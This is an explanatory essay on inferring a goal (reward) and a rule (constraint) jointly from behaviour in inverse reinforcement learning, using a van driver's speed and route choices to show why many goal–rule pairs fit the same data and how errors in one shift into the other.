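# How errors move between goals and rules inferred from the same data

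## What does it mean to infer a goal and a rule from the same behaviour?

Engineers who want a robot, a self-driving car or a chatbot to behave well often cannot write down what good behaviour is. So they have the machine learn it from recordings of what people do or from people's judgments of what the machine does. These data reflect both a goal, which people pursue as far as they can, and a rule, which they follow no matter what they give up by doing so. The aim is to learn both, usually from a single set of data.

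A van driver who always drives at 30 miles an hour may like that speed, or may want to drive at 50 but be obeying a limit of 30. Someone who sees only the speedometer cannot tell which.

In the driving example, let x be the speed and g the speed the driver prefers. The driver tries to make −½(x − g)² as large as possible. This is zero at the preferred speed and falls faster the further the driver is from it, so a driver who prefers 30 loses half a point at 31 and fifty points at 40. A rule, if there is one, has the form x ≤ b. The first driver has g = 30 and no limit, the second has g = 50 and b = 30, and both drive at 30. The limit need not be on any road sign. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers tend to set themselves an implicit speed limit that depends on traffic, weather and social norms.

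### Constrained Markov decision processes

Choosing one speed is a single decision. A day's driving is a long string of them, and each changes the situation in which the driver makes the next. The usual mathematical description of such a string is a Markov decision process. Its parts, for the van, are these:

- A state is the situation at one moment, such as the van's position and speed and the traffic around it.
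- An action is something the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing) can do in that state, such as braking.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. Braking on a wet road usually stops the van in time, but not always. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.
- The reward is a number for each step, say one point for every parcel delivered.
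- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a parcel delivered now.

A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might include braking at an amber light nine times in ten. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

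A constrained Markov decision process has two further parts. The cost is a second number for each step, which measures how far the behaviour uses up or breaks a rule, for example 1 for every minute above the speed limit. The threshold is the largest total cost that the rule allows, for example five minutes. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

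where r is the reward, c the cost, ε the threshold, sₜ and aₜ the state and action at step t, and E the average over everything that chance might do. The formulation is Eitan Altman's, from 1999. Twenty years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it the de facto standard and proposed that research on safe learning adopt it generally.

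Whether a rule is hard or soft depends on its threshold. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the threshold is the lowest cost possible, usually zero, so the forbidden thing may never happen. With a higher threshold the constraint is soft, and some journeys may exceed it as long as the average does not. "Never exceed 30" is hard, while "speed for no more than five minutes a day on average" is soft, so a driver can speed for twenty minutes on a Tuesday and still keep the rule if other days bring the average down. But even a soft rule doesn't allow the driver to exceed that average in exchange for delivering more parcels.

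Ray and colleagues list alternatives to rules that cap the overall average: rules that cap the probability of a high total cost, rules that cap the average over only the worst outcomes, and rules that apply in each state separately.

### The multiplier

Suppose we replace the limit on the driver who wants 50 with a charge of λ for each mile an hour. The driver now maximises −½(x − 50)² − λx. Going slightly faster gains the driver 50 − x per mile an hour and costs λ, so the driver chooses the speed where the two are equal, x = 50 − λ. With a charge of 20, the driver goes 30, the same speed as under the limit.

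The Lagrange multiplier, or multiplier for short, is the penalty per unit of cost at which an agent without the rule behaves like one with it. The combined reward is the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. For this driver it is −½(x − 50)² − 20x, which equals −½(x − 30)² − 800. The constant 800 doesn't affect any choice, so this is effectively the reward of the driver who simply likes 30.

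The multiplier also measures how much the driver's score would improve if the limit were raised slightly. A driver who wants to go 50 scores −200 at a limit of 30 and would score −180.5 at 31, so one more mile an hour improves the score by about 20. If the driver wanted to go only 25, a limit of 30 would have no effect, so the constraint would not be binding and the multiplier would be zero.

The multiplier's size depends on how the cost is defined, so a multiplier is meaningless until the unit of cost is specified. If a flat fine for any speed over 30 replaces the charge per mile an hour, the driver compares −200 for staying at 30 with 0 minus the fine for going at 50. Any fine above 200 then keeps the driver at 30.

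In practice nobody knows the right penalty beforehand, so algorithms find it by adjustment. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for safe learning, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer fixes the fine, and if trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly even after paying its fines. In constrained reinforcement learning the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that limit.

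The same loop works for the van. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each round adds a fraction of the current violation to the multiplier, which may never fall below zero. If the multiplier starts at zero and the fraction is one half, the driver first goes at 50, which is 20 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 10. The driver then slows to 40, the multiplier rises to 15, and the speed drops to 35. Over further rounds, the multiplier approaches 20 and the speed approaches 30.

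Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the constrained problem has the same solution as the problem with the combined reward, where a penalty replaces the rule, under two conditions. Some policy must satisfy the constraints with room to spare, and the objective must include a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique. Without such a term, every policy that is best under the rule is also best for the combined reward, but the combined reward may have other best policies, which can break the rule.

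### Noisy choice and pairwise preferences

Real people do not maximise anything exactly, so a learner needs a model of their mistakes. The most common one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used over 100,000 miles of GPS data to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many probability distributions over routes match the drivers' average use of motorways, side streets and left turns. They chose the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. A route's probability is then proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely and better ones are exponentially more likely. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a prediction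 based on expected travel time.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) adds a parameter, β, to the rule, so that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(β × reward). As β grows, the agent approaches a perfect optimiser, and at β = 0 it acts at random. A hard constraint sets the probability of forbidden paths to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

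Noise makes the two van drivers look less alike. With β = 1, the speeds of the driver who likes 30 form a bell curve around 30, and they are more than one mile an hour off about a third of the time. The driver who wants 50 under a hard limit never exceeds 30, and is about 800 million times as likely to be at 30 as at 29. An observer who trusts this model of noise could tell them apart, unless the observer also allows for a driver whose liking for speed drops abruptly above 30.

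With a soft limit, however, the driver who wants 50 has to keep to 30 only on average. Exponential choice then gives exactly the same bell curve of speeds as for the driver who likes 30, because the combined reward is the same.

Sometimes the data are judgements instead of behaviour. Developers of chatbots show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. The standard link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces to a paper by Bradley and Terry of 1952. If A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

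P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is exponential choice with only two options. Suppose a judge who shares the first driver's taste compares a trip at 30 with a trip at 32. The rewards are 0 and −2, so the judge picks the slower trip with probability 0.88. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be one half. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that training shows which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher, but not whether either is any good.

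The model is the default for training on pairwise preferences, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, which it says real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and separate judgements are independent. The single-number assumption is the most problematic here because a judge may be applying a taste and a rule at once.

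### Three inverse problems

Finding good behaviour for a given reward and constraint is the forward problem. The inverse problems start from the behaviour and go back.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed an early version for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An observer who assumes that the van driver is under no limit concludes that g = 30. Even when only the reward is unknown, many rewards generally fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and Ng and Russell had to add rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. Knowing the constraints can increase the number of rewards that fit. If the observer knows that there is a limit of 30, a speed of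 30 fits any preferred speed from 30 upwards.

In inverse constraint learning, the learner knows the reward and infers the constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit rules out anything above 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot exceed 4 m/s². Their method takes the generic model, a reward such as "get there quickly" and records of actual trips, and searches for the restrictions that make those trips most probable. Under exponential choice, forbidding a path redistributes its probability among the remaining paths. The best candidates are therefore restrictions that rule out attractive paths nobody took, and a restriction is excluded if even one recorded trip violates it.

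For the van, an observer who knows that g = 50 sees the driver pass up every speed between 30 and 50 and infers a limit of 30. Strictly, the behaviour is evidence only against speeds between 30 and 70, which the driver would have preferred to 30. It doesn't show whether 80 is allowed, because this driver would not go at 80 anyway. Several rules therefore fit here too, and the usual response is to look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the data. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also describes this approach.

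The joint problem is to infer the goal and the rule at once. A speed of 30 then shows only that the smaller of g and b is 30, and infinitely many pairs fit. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe this problem as relatively unexplored, and most methods avoid it by treating the reward as known. That assumption is hard to defend on a real road, where the observer isn't told what each driver wants. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of city traffic, where some drivers are aggressive and others cautious, some want the shortest route and others the prettiest, and all of them face the same speed limits and lane boundaries.

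A combined reward can already predict the behaviour, but the main reason to separate the goal from the rule is that goals change from task to task, while rules are meant to stay. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Ray and colleagues similarly conjecture that a reward learned for assembling one product may be of little use for the next, whereas a learned cost for striking a human remains relevant whatever the robot builds. A combined reward ties the rule to its original goal and may fail to enforce it when the goal changes. Separating the two also lets a robot learn the goal without adopting limits that apply only to the demonstrator. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), for example, the human demonstrator can choose from only some of the robot's possible actions.

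## Why do many pairs of goal and rule explain the same behaviour?

The two van drivers belong to a much larger family. Take a third driver, who prefers 40 and pays a penalty of 10 for each mile an hour. Multiplying out gives

−½(x − 40)² − 10x
= −½x² + 40x − 800 − 10x
= −½x² + 30x − 800
= −½(x − 30)² − 350.

The last line is the reward of the driver who simply likes 30, minus a constant. More generally, for a driver who prefers g and has a penalty of λ per mile an hour, the same steps give −½(x − (g − λ))² plus a constant, so the speed depends only on the difference g − λ. An observer who sees 30 learns only that g − λ = 30. A preference for 60 with a penalty of 30 fits, as does a preference for 200 with a penalty of 170. An observer who overestimates the preferred speed by ten will never notice if they also overestimate the penalty by ten.

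Each of these penalties is also the multiplier of a limit of 30 for a driver with a different preferred speed, so each can represent a rule.

### From one speed to a whole day

A day's driving involves many states and actions, so the argument needs a description of behaviour in which total reward and total cost are both simple sums. The occupancy measure is such a description:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

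The occupancy of a state s and action a is the share of its time that the agent spends taking a in s, with later steps discounted. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, and the weights of all steps add up to one. If a van speeds only in its first step, its occupancy on speeding is 0.1.

The average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times occupancy, written r·μ. The average cost is likewise c·μ, so a rule has the form c·μ ≤ b, where b is the threshold on this averaged scale. Each policy has one occupancy measure, which determines the policy except in states the agent never visits. The possible measures form a solid with flat faces, and a rule cuts a piece off it.

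Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the agent's problem as maximising r·μ − f(μ) among the measures that keep the rule, where f is called a regulariser. If f is the negative of the entropy (how random the policy is), the agent makes the exponential choices described earlier.

The earlier result that a penalty can replace a rule is their Proposition 3.4. In this notation, it replaces the constrained problem with maximising (r − λc)·μ − f(μ) without constraints, for some multiplier λ ≥ 0. With several rules, each has its own multiplier. The proposition assumes that some policy satisfies the rules with a margin, which guarantees that a finite penalty is enough. It also assumes that f is strictly convex, so only one behaviour can be best, because mixing two different but equally good behaviours would always give a better one.

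### An example with two actions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with one state and two actions. The actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule caps the probability of the second action at 3/4. In the van example, suppose the driver chooses each morning between side streets, worth 0, and a toll motorway, worth 2. The employer pays the toll on at most three mornings in four, on average.

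Without the cap, a driver following exponential choice would use the motorway with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. This exceeds the cap, so the driver uses the motorway on exactly three quarters of mornings, and the behaviour is (1/4, 3/4).

Now suppose an observer doesn't know about the cap. Under exponential choice, the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the difference in reward. The ratio is 3, so the difference must be ln 3, or about 1.10. The observer concludes that side streets are worth 0 and the motorway 1.10, and these rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly. The multiplier equals the difference between the true reward and the inferred one, which is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90.

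An observer who does know about the cap can conclude only that the motorway is worth at least 1.10, because the driver would stop at 3/4 whether it was worth 2, 5 or 100. That range includes the true reward.

### When no penalty can replace the rule

Both conditions of the proposition matter. Suppose first that the driver has no randomness, which removes the strictly convex term, and that the motorway is worth 1. Under the cap, the best policy is still to take the motorway on three mornings in four. But with a penalty below 1 the driver takes it every morning, and with a penalty above 1 the driver never takes it. At exactly 1 the driver is indifferent, so taking it on three mornings in four is a best policy, but so is taking it every morning, which breaks the cap.

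Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a starker example in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Two rules each cap the probability of one of two actions at one half, so the only permitted policy is to choose between them with a fair coin toss. Without the rules, a reward makes the coin toss optimal only if it values both actions equally, and then always taking the first action is optimal too, even though it breaks a rule. This happens because an unconstrained problem of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one may not. Lindner and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot guarantee safety.

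They also show that one penalty may not work for two goals. If one driver values both roads equally and another prefers the motorway by one point, no single penalty added to their rewards makes the coin toss optimal for both, although a single pair of rules does.

The coin toss result is a problem for learners who assume that people optimise perfectly. With exponential choice, a reward that values both roads equally produces only the coin toss. But even with this randomness, a combined reward matches a rule for only one goal at a time, so the same penalty can't be shared between goals. If the motorway were worth 3 instead of 2, the multiplier for the employer's cap would be 1.90 instead of 0.90.

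The other condition fails for hard rules. If the employer never pays for the motorway, no policy can keep the rule with room to spare, because the driver can't use the motorway on fewer than zero mornings. With exponential choice, the penalty needed to hold the driver to a share p of mornings is 2 − ln(p/(1 − p)). This is about 6.6 for a cap of one morning in a hundred and about 15.8 for one in a million. It grows without limit as the cap approaches zero, because exponential choice gives every action some chance as long as its reward is finite. Only a reward of minus infinity matches a ban exactly, but a large penalty is close enough in practice. At a penalty of 15.8, the driver would break the ban about once in 2,700 years, so no observer could tell the difference.

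### All the rewards that fit

Some ambiguity about the reward exists even when there are no rules. The main source is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Assign each state any number η(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Say that the depot has a potential of 10, every other place has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.9. The driver then receives 10 extra points for each step that starts at the depot and loses 9 for each step that ends there. Driving back to the depot costs 9 points now and brings in 10 at the next step, which are worth 9 now. The two cancel. Over a whole day, everything cancels except the potential of the place where the van started, which the driver cannot change. So the best policy stays the same, although the reward may look quite different. In a problem with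 one state, such as the motorway example, shaping just adds a constant.

With exponential choice, known dynamics and no rules, this is essentially the only ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for the economists' version of the model, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a counting argument that makes the result plausible. In a state with four actions, the reward has four numbers, but the policy gives only three independent ones because the four probabilities add up to one. One number per state is therefore undetermined, and a potential consists of exactly one number per state.

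Rules add to this. Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour lists every reward for which a given behaviour μ is the best one allowed. When the regulariser is smooth, they are the rewards of the form

r = ∇f(μ) + shaping + k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + … , with every k ≥ 0,

plus a further term, discussed below, for actions that the agent never takes. The sum runs over the binding constraints only, and c₁, c₂ and so on are their costs. The first term, the gradient of the regulariser, is what an observer who had never heard of any rules would infer. In the motorway example, it is (0, 1.10) up to a constant.

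The terms with k are the new part. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums a cone, because it starts from a point and spreads outwards without end. In the example there is one binding rule, with a cost of 1 for the motorway and 0 for side streets, so the rewards that fit are

(0, 1.10) + a constant + k(0, 1), with k ≥ 0.

The true reward has k = 0.90, which is the multiplier. Points further along the cone represent drivers who want the motorway more, so the cap holds them back more. The cone has no points where the motorway is worth less than 1.10, because the driver would then use it on fewer than three mornings in four and the cap would have no effect.

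The theorem holds because no small change to the best allowed behaviour can improve the score while keeping the rules. Any small change that would improve the score must therefore break a rule, and the reward can favour such changes by any amount because the agent cannot make them. Two binding rules give two such directions of change, and a rule that doesn't bind adds none.

The further term covers actions with a probability of zero. If an agent never takes an action, that action's reward could be much lower without changing the agent's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by replacing entropy with another regulariser, half the sum of the squared probabilities, and removing the cap. With rewards of 0 for side streets and 2 for the motorway, the driver then takes the motorway every morning, and would do the same if side streets were worth −1,000. Exponential choice avoids this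 problem because it gives every action some chance.

Some of this ambiguity matters when the dynamics or limits change. Shaping cancels only under the dynamics it was built for, and moving along the cone leaves behaviour unchanged only while the cap stays in place. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is safe to reuse under other dynamics and limits only if it is correct up to a constant, and they give a condition on the reward's features that ensures this.

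### When the rule is unknown as well

Theorem 4.5 assumes that the observer knows each rule's cost and threshold. An observer who also has to infer these faces much worse ambiguity.

Let μ* be the observed behaviour, and let q be any reward that explains it without a rule, such as (0, 1.10). Now pick any reward r whatsoever and any positive number λ, and define a rule by

c = (r − q)/λ and b = c·μ*.

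The combined reward r − λc is then q, and the observed behaviour meets the rule with equality. To check that this behaviour is also the best one allowed, take any other behaviour μ that keeps the rule. Its score is

r·μ − f(μ) = [q·μ − f(μ)] + λ c·μ ≤ [q·μ* − f(μ*)] + λb = r·μ* − f(μ*).

The inequality holds because μ* is the best behaviour for q, and because c·μ is at most b. So every reward fits the behaviour if the observer can choose the rule to go with it.

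So a change in the cost can cancel any error in the reward. Adding h to an action's reward and h/λ to its cost leaves the combined reward unchanged. The threshold then becomes the observed behaviour's cost under the new cost function.

The table below lists pairs of goal and rule for the motorway example. In every row, the driver makes exponential choices and takes the motorway on exactly 75% of mornings. The multipliers are based on a cost of 1 for each use of the road that the rule restricts.

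| Value of the motorway, compared with side streets | Rule | Multiplier | Motorway use if the rule were lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | None | None | 75% |
| 2 | Motorway on at most 3/4 of mornings | 0.90 | 88% |
| 5 | Motorway on at most 3/4 of mornings | 3.90 | 99% |
| 0 | Side streets on at most 1/4 of mornings | 1.10 | 50% |
| −5 | Side streets on at most 1/4 of mornings | 6.10 | 0.7% |

The driver in the last row strongly dislikes the motorway and uses it only because a rule restricts the side streets, perhaps to keep vans away from a school. So the observer cannot even tell which road the driver prefers.

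Some pairs differ only in notation. Doubling both the cost and the threshold gives the same rule in different units, with half the multiplier. Adding the same constant to both also gives the same rule, which is useful if the formula above produces negative costs. But the rows of the table differ in substance, since the predictions in the last column range from almost no motorway use to almost exclusive motorway use.

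Even in small problems, the observer has to infer many more numbers than the behaviour provides. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour test their theory on a grid of 36 cells with four moves in each. Fully describing the policy on this grid takes 108 independent numbers. Describing the reward takes 144, and an unknown cost adds another 144 plus a threshold.

Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that inferring a goal and a rule together can make each much more ambiguous. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) identifies the same difficulty in learning a reward alongside constraints, and adds that learning both would require specifying which combinations of reward and constraint to prefer. The derivation above supports this, because the behaviour alone gives no basis for choosing among those combinations.

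### Two extreme explanations

Two of these pairs of goal and rule can explain almost any behaviour, but they disagree about everything except the behaviour itself.

One attributes everything to preference and has no rules. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

For the motorway driver, this formula gives rewards of log(1/4) = −1.39 for side streets and log(3/4) = −0.29 for the motorway, which again differ by 1.10. The formula also works for sequences of decisions. With this reward and the usual bonus for randomness, the best achievable total from every state is zero, so where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(log π), which is π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025)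 states the result as a lemma, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the formula the trivial estimator.

The formula restates the behaviour without explaining it. Suppose the driver often turns left at a junction because the depot is that way. The trivial estimator infers a preference for left turns there, so it predicts that the driver will keep turning left even if the depot moves. It also treats the effect of a rule as a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the learned reward can absorb constraints and beliefs when a model leaves out part of the situation. A driver who seems to dislike a street may avoid it only because vans aren't allowed there.

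The opposite explanation attributes all the behaviour to rules. The agent has no preferences, so the reward is the same for every action, and anything the observer has not seen is forbidden. A constant reward makes all permitted policies equally good, so whatever the agent did was optimal. For the motorway driver, the rules would be that the motorway share may not exceed 3/4 and the side-street share may not exceed 1/4, which leaves exactly one permitted policy.

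Lindner and colleagues prove a general version for several demonstrators who follow the same rules but may have different goals. Costs are averages, so a mixture of two permitted behaviours is also permitted. If two drivers use the motorway on 50% and 75% of mornings, then 60% must also be allowed, but an observer cannot infer from the data that 80% is. For any policy that is not a mixture of the demonstrated ones, some combination of rewards and rules makes every demonstration optimal but forbids that policy. Without further assumptions, the mixtures are therefore the largest set of policies that an observer can be certain are safe.

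That makes this explanation sensible for a cautious robot to act on. But it is usually implausible as an account of the actual rules, since most of what people never do is allowed. Learning algorithms still tend towards it, even when they are given the reward. Kim, Swamy and colleagues explain why. Their basic method repeatedly looks for the constraint that best separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's. If the learner gets a bonus for randomness, as is common, it occasionally visits every state it can reach. Forbidding a state that the expert never visited then always improves the separation, even if nothing is wrong with that state, so the method tends to forbid all such states.

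When the observer doesn't model noise, a constant reward fits any behaviour even without rules, so the observer can also infer one by accident. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a standard solver may return such a reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Observers also face sampling error, which is easy to confuse with this ambiguity, because they see a limited number of mornings. After 100 mornings, an estimate of the motorway's advantage in the combined reward would be about 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. After 10,000 mornings, the standard error falls to 0.023. More data can make this error as small as the observer likes, but they only make the estimate of the combined reward more precise. The observer still can't tell the five rows of the table apart,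 because they all give the same probability for every possible record of mornings, however long it is.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how much data is enough to deal with sampling error when the rules are known. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, none larger than R in size, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. To come within ε of the expert's score with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

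N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ)

demonstrations, rounded up, of sufficient length. With ten features no larger than 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 19,173 demonstrations, each 42 steps long if γ = 0.9. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

This guarantees good behaviour under the original rules, but not that the learned reward is the right one. In the grid experiment, when the rules were known, the error in the policy fell towards zero as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 10,000. But how close the learned reward came to the true one depended heavily on which set of candidate rewards the learner searched. It came much closer when the learner limited the sum of the weights' absolute values than when it limited the sum of their squares. This is probably because the first limit favours rewards with few non-zero weights, and the true reward was zero in all but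 two cells.

Sampling error and ambiguity can also occur together. A driver who takes a certain bridge on 1% of mornings has a 37% chance of not taking it in 100 mornings, and an observer who assumes that everything unseen is forbidden would then wrongly conclude that the bridge is forbidden. Observing more mornings will correct that mistake, but not the same mistake about a legal bridge that is so far out of the way that the driver never uses it.

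The same problem arises with human judgements. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who compare two options while paying only partial attention. Their answers depend on how much better one option is, how closely they attend, and how strongly they lean towards a default answer. For any rewards and levels of attention, the defaults can be chosen to fit the observed answers, much as the cost can in the formula c = (r − q)/λ. The paper concludes that neither a larger reward model nor more passively collected comparisons can recover the true reward on their own.

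How much other kinds of data can help depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that when a person may plan badly in unknown ways, behaviour doesn't determine a unique split into a planning method and a reward, and that watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem. An agent that pursues its goal competently within fixed rules is an easier case, because its behaviour changes predictably when the rules or the rewards change. In the motorway example, data from a single month without the cap would distinguish between most of the rows in the table.

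A prior belief about which explanations are likely doesn't remove the ambiguity either, although it gives the observer a basis for choosing. If an observer starts out thinking that the employer's cap is three times as likely as a mild taste for the motorway, the odds will still be three to one after a million mornings, because each morning's choice is equally probable under both explanations.

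## How does an error about the goal become an error about the rule?

Most methods assume either the goal or the rule, usually the goal in the form of a reward, and infer the other from the behaviour, rather than keeping track of every pair that fits. A mistake in what they assume then causes a matching mistake in what they infer. The size of this second mistake follows from the conditions that the best behaviour under a rule must meet.

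### The balance at a binding constraint

These are the KKT conditions, named after the mathematicians William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. For a van driver with speed x, preferred speed g, limit b and multiplier λ, there are four:

- x ≤ b. The driver keeps the rule.
- λ ≥ 0. Using up the rule has a price and never a bonus.
- λ(x − b) = 0. The multiplier is zero unless the driver is exactly at the limit.
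- g − x = λ. What the driver would gain by going slightly faster equals the price of doing so.

The last condition turns an error about the goal into an error about the rule. Its general form at a binding constraint is ∇r = λ∇c, where ∇r is the gradient of the reward (the direction in which the agent would most like to move, and how strongly), λ is the multiplier, and ∇c is the gradient of the cost. A whole journey has one such equation for every coordinate of every state and action, with extra multipliers for the laws of motion that link one step to the next.

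For a driver seen at 30, the last condition gives λ = g − 30. Suppose the driver wants to go 50 and the limit is 30, but the observer thinks the driver wants to go 60. The observer still infers the correct limit, but calculates a multiplier of 30 instead of 20. This error is harmless if a robot then obeys the limit of 30. But if the robot has a goal of 50 and uses the multiplier as a penalty, losing 30 for each mile an hour, it will drive at 20.

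If there is no rule, an error about the goal determines where the observer infers one. For example, a driver with no speed limit prefers to drive at 30 in town and 40 on the ring road. An observer who assumes the driver prefers 50 everywhere infers a limit of 30 in town and 40 on the ring road.

The direction of the error also matters. If the observer assumes that the driver prefers 25, the last condition gives λ = −5, which the second condition rules out. No upper limit can explain why someone who prefers 25 drives at 30, so the observer would have to invent a minimum speed of 30.

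An observer who knew when a rule was binding could infer the rule without knowing the reward. Papadimitriou and Li (2023) prove this for rules with straight boundaries in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*. On a map, two known points on a straight boundary determine the line, and in n dimensions n independent points are enough. But recordings don't label the moments when a rule was binding, so the observer has to infer them from the reward, by looking for places where the driver passed up a higher reward. For this case, Papadimitriou and Li's method takes the reward as known and searches for the boundaries and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions.

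### An invented limit and an invented taste

Suppose the driver simply likes driving at 30, and an analyst wrongly assumes g = 50. The last condition then gives λ = 20. Because λ is positive, the third condition requires the driver to be exactly at a limit, so the analyst infers b = 30. All four conditions hold, and the analyst has no sign that the limit doesn't exist.

An analyst who assumes there are no limits makes the opposite mistake. That assumption sets λ to zero, so a driver who wants to drive at 50 but obeys a limit of 30 seems to prefer 30.

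Even an analyst who knows the limit can make this second mistake. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, study the control engineers' version of inverse reinforcement learning with noisy recordings. Suppose the van's speed readings scatter around 30. Each reading has zero chance of being exactly 30, so the third condition sets the multiplier to zero for every reading. The analyst then treats each reading as a free choice and concludes that the driver likes 30.

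Treating readings above the limit as if they were exactly at it isn't enough to fix the van's estimate. The readings just below 30 still count as free choices, and if the noise is symmetric, the least-squares estimate of g stays at 30. Rickenbach and colleagues instead replace the rule with a penalty on any excess over the limit, and approximate the penalty so that the method doesn't have to sort readings strictly into binding and slack (not binding). In simulations of three systems with noisy recordings, this method estimated the objective better than the traditional approaches.

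### Inferring prohibitions from what people don't do

Most constraint learners rely on the inference that an alternative is forbidden if it would have earned more reward and the expert didn't take it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this into an algorithm. Given safe demonstrations and known objectives, the algorithm samples other trajectories that would have achieved the objective better and labels them unsafe. It then solves an integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number variables) to find a forbidden region that every unsafe trajectory enters and no demonstration does. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) extends the idea to robot arms and drones, whose rules involve many more dimensions.

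A recent version comes with a short proof. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, take a stretch of H steps from an expert's trajectory and imagine a different series of actions from the same starting state. They score any such series by

J = Σ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γᴴ V*(x_H),

where the sum runs over the H steps, xₕ and uₕ are the state and action at step h, and V* is the most that anyone could still earn from the final state while keeping the rules. If no allowed way of continuing exists, V* is minus infinity. The V* term is there because a van can gain time on one street and then lose more than it gained in the traffic jam at the end.

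Their Lemma 1 assumes that the expert's trajectory is the highest-scoring of all the allowed ones. Any other trajectory that scores higher must therefore break the constraint in at least one of its H steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the alternative scores higher and breaks no rule at any step. Its score can't be minus infinity, so some allowed continuation exists. Joining the alternative to the best such continuation gives an allowed trajectory that earns more than the expert's from the same state. This is impossible because the expert's trajectory was the best allowed one.

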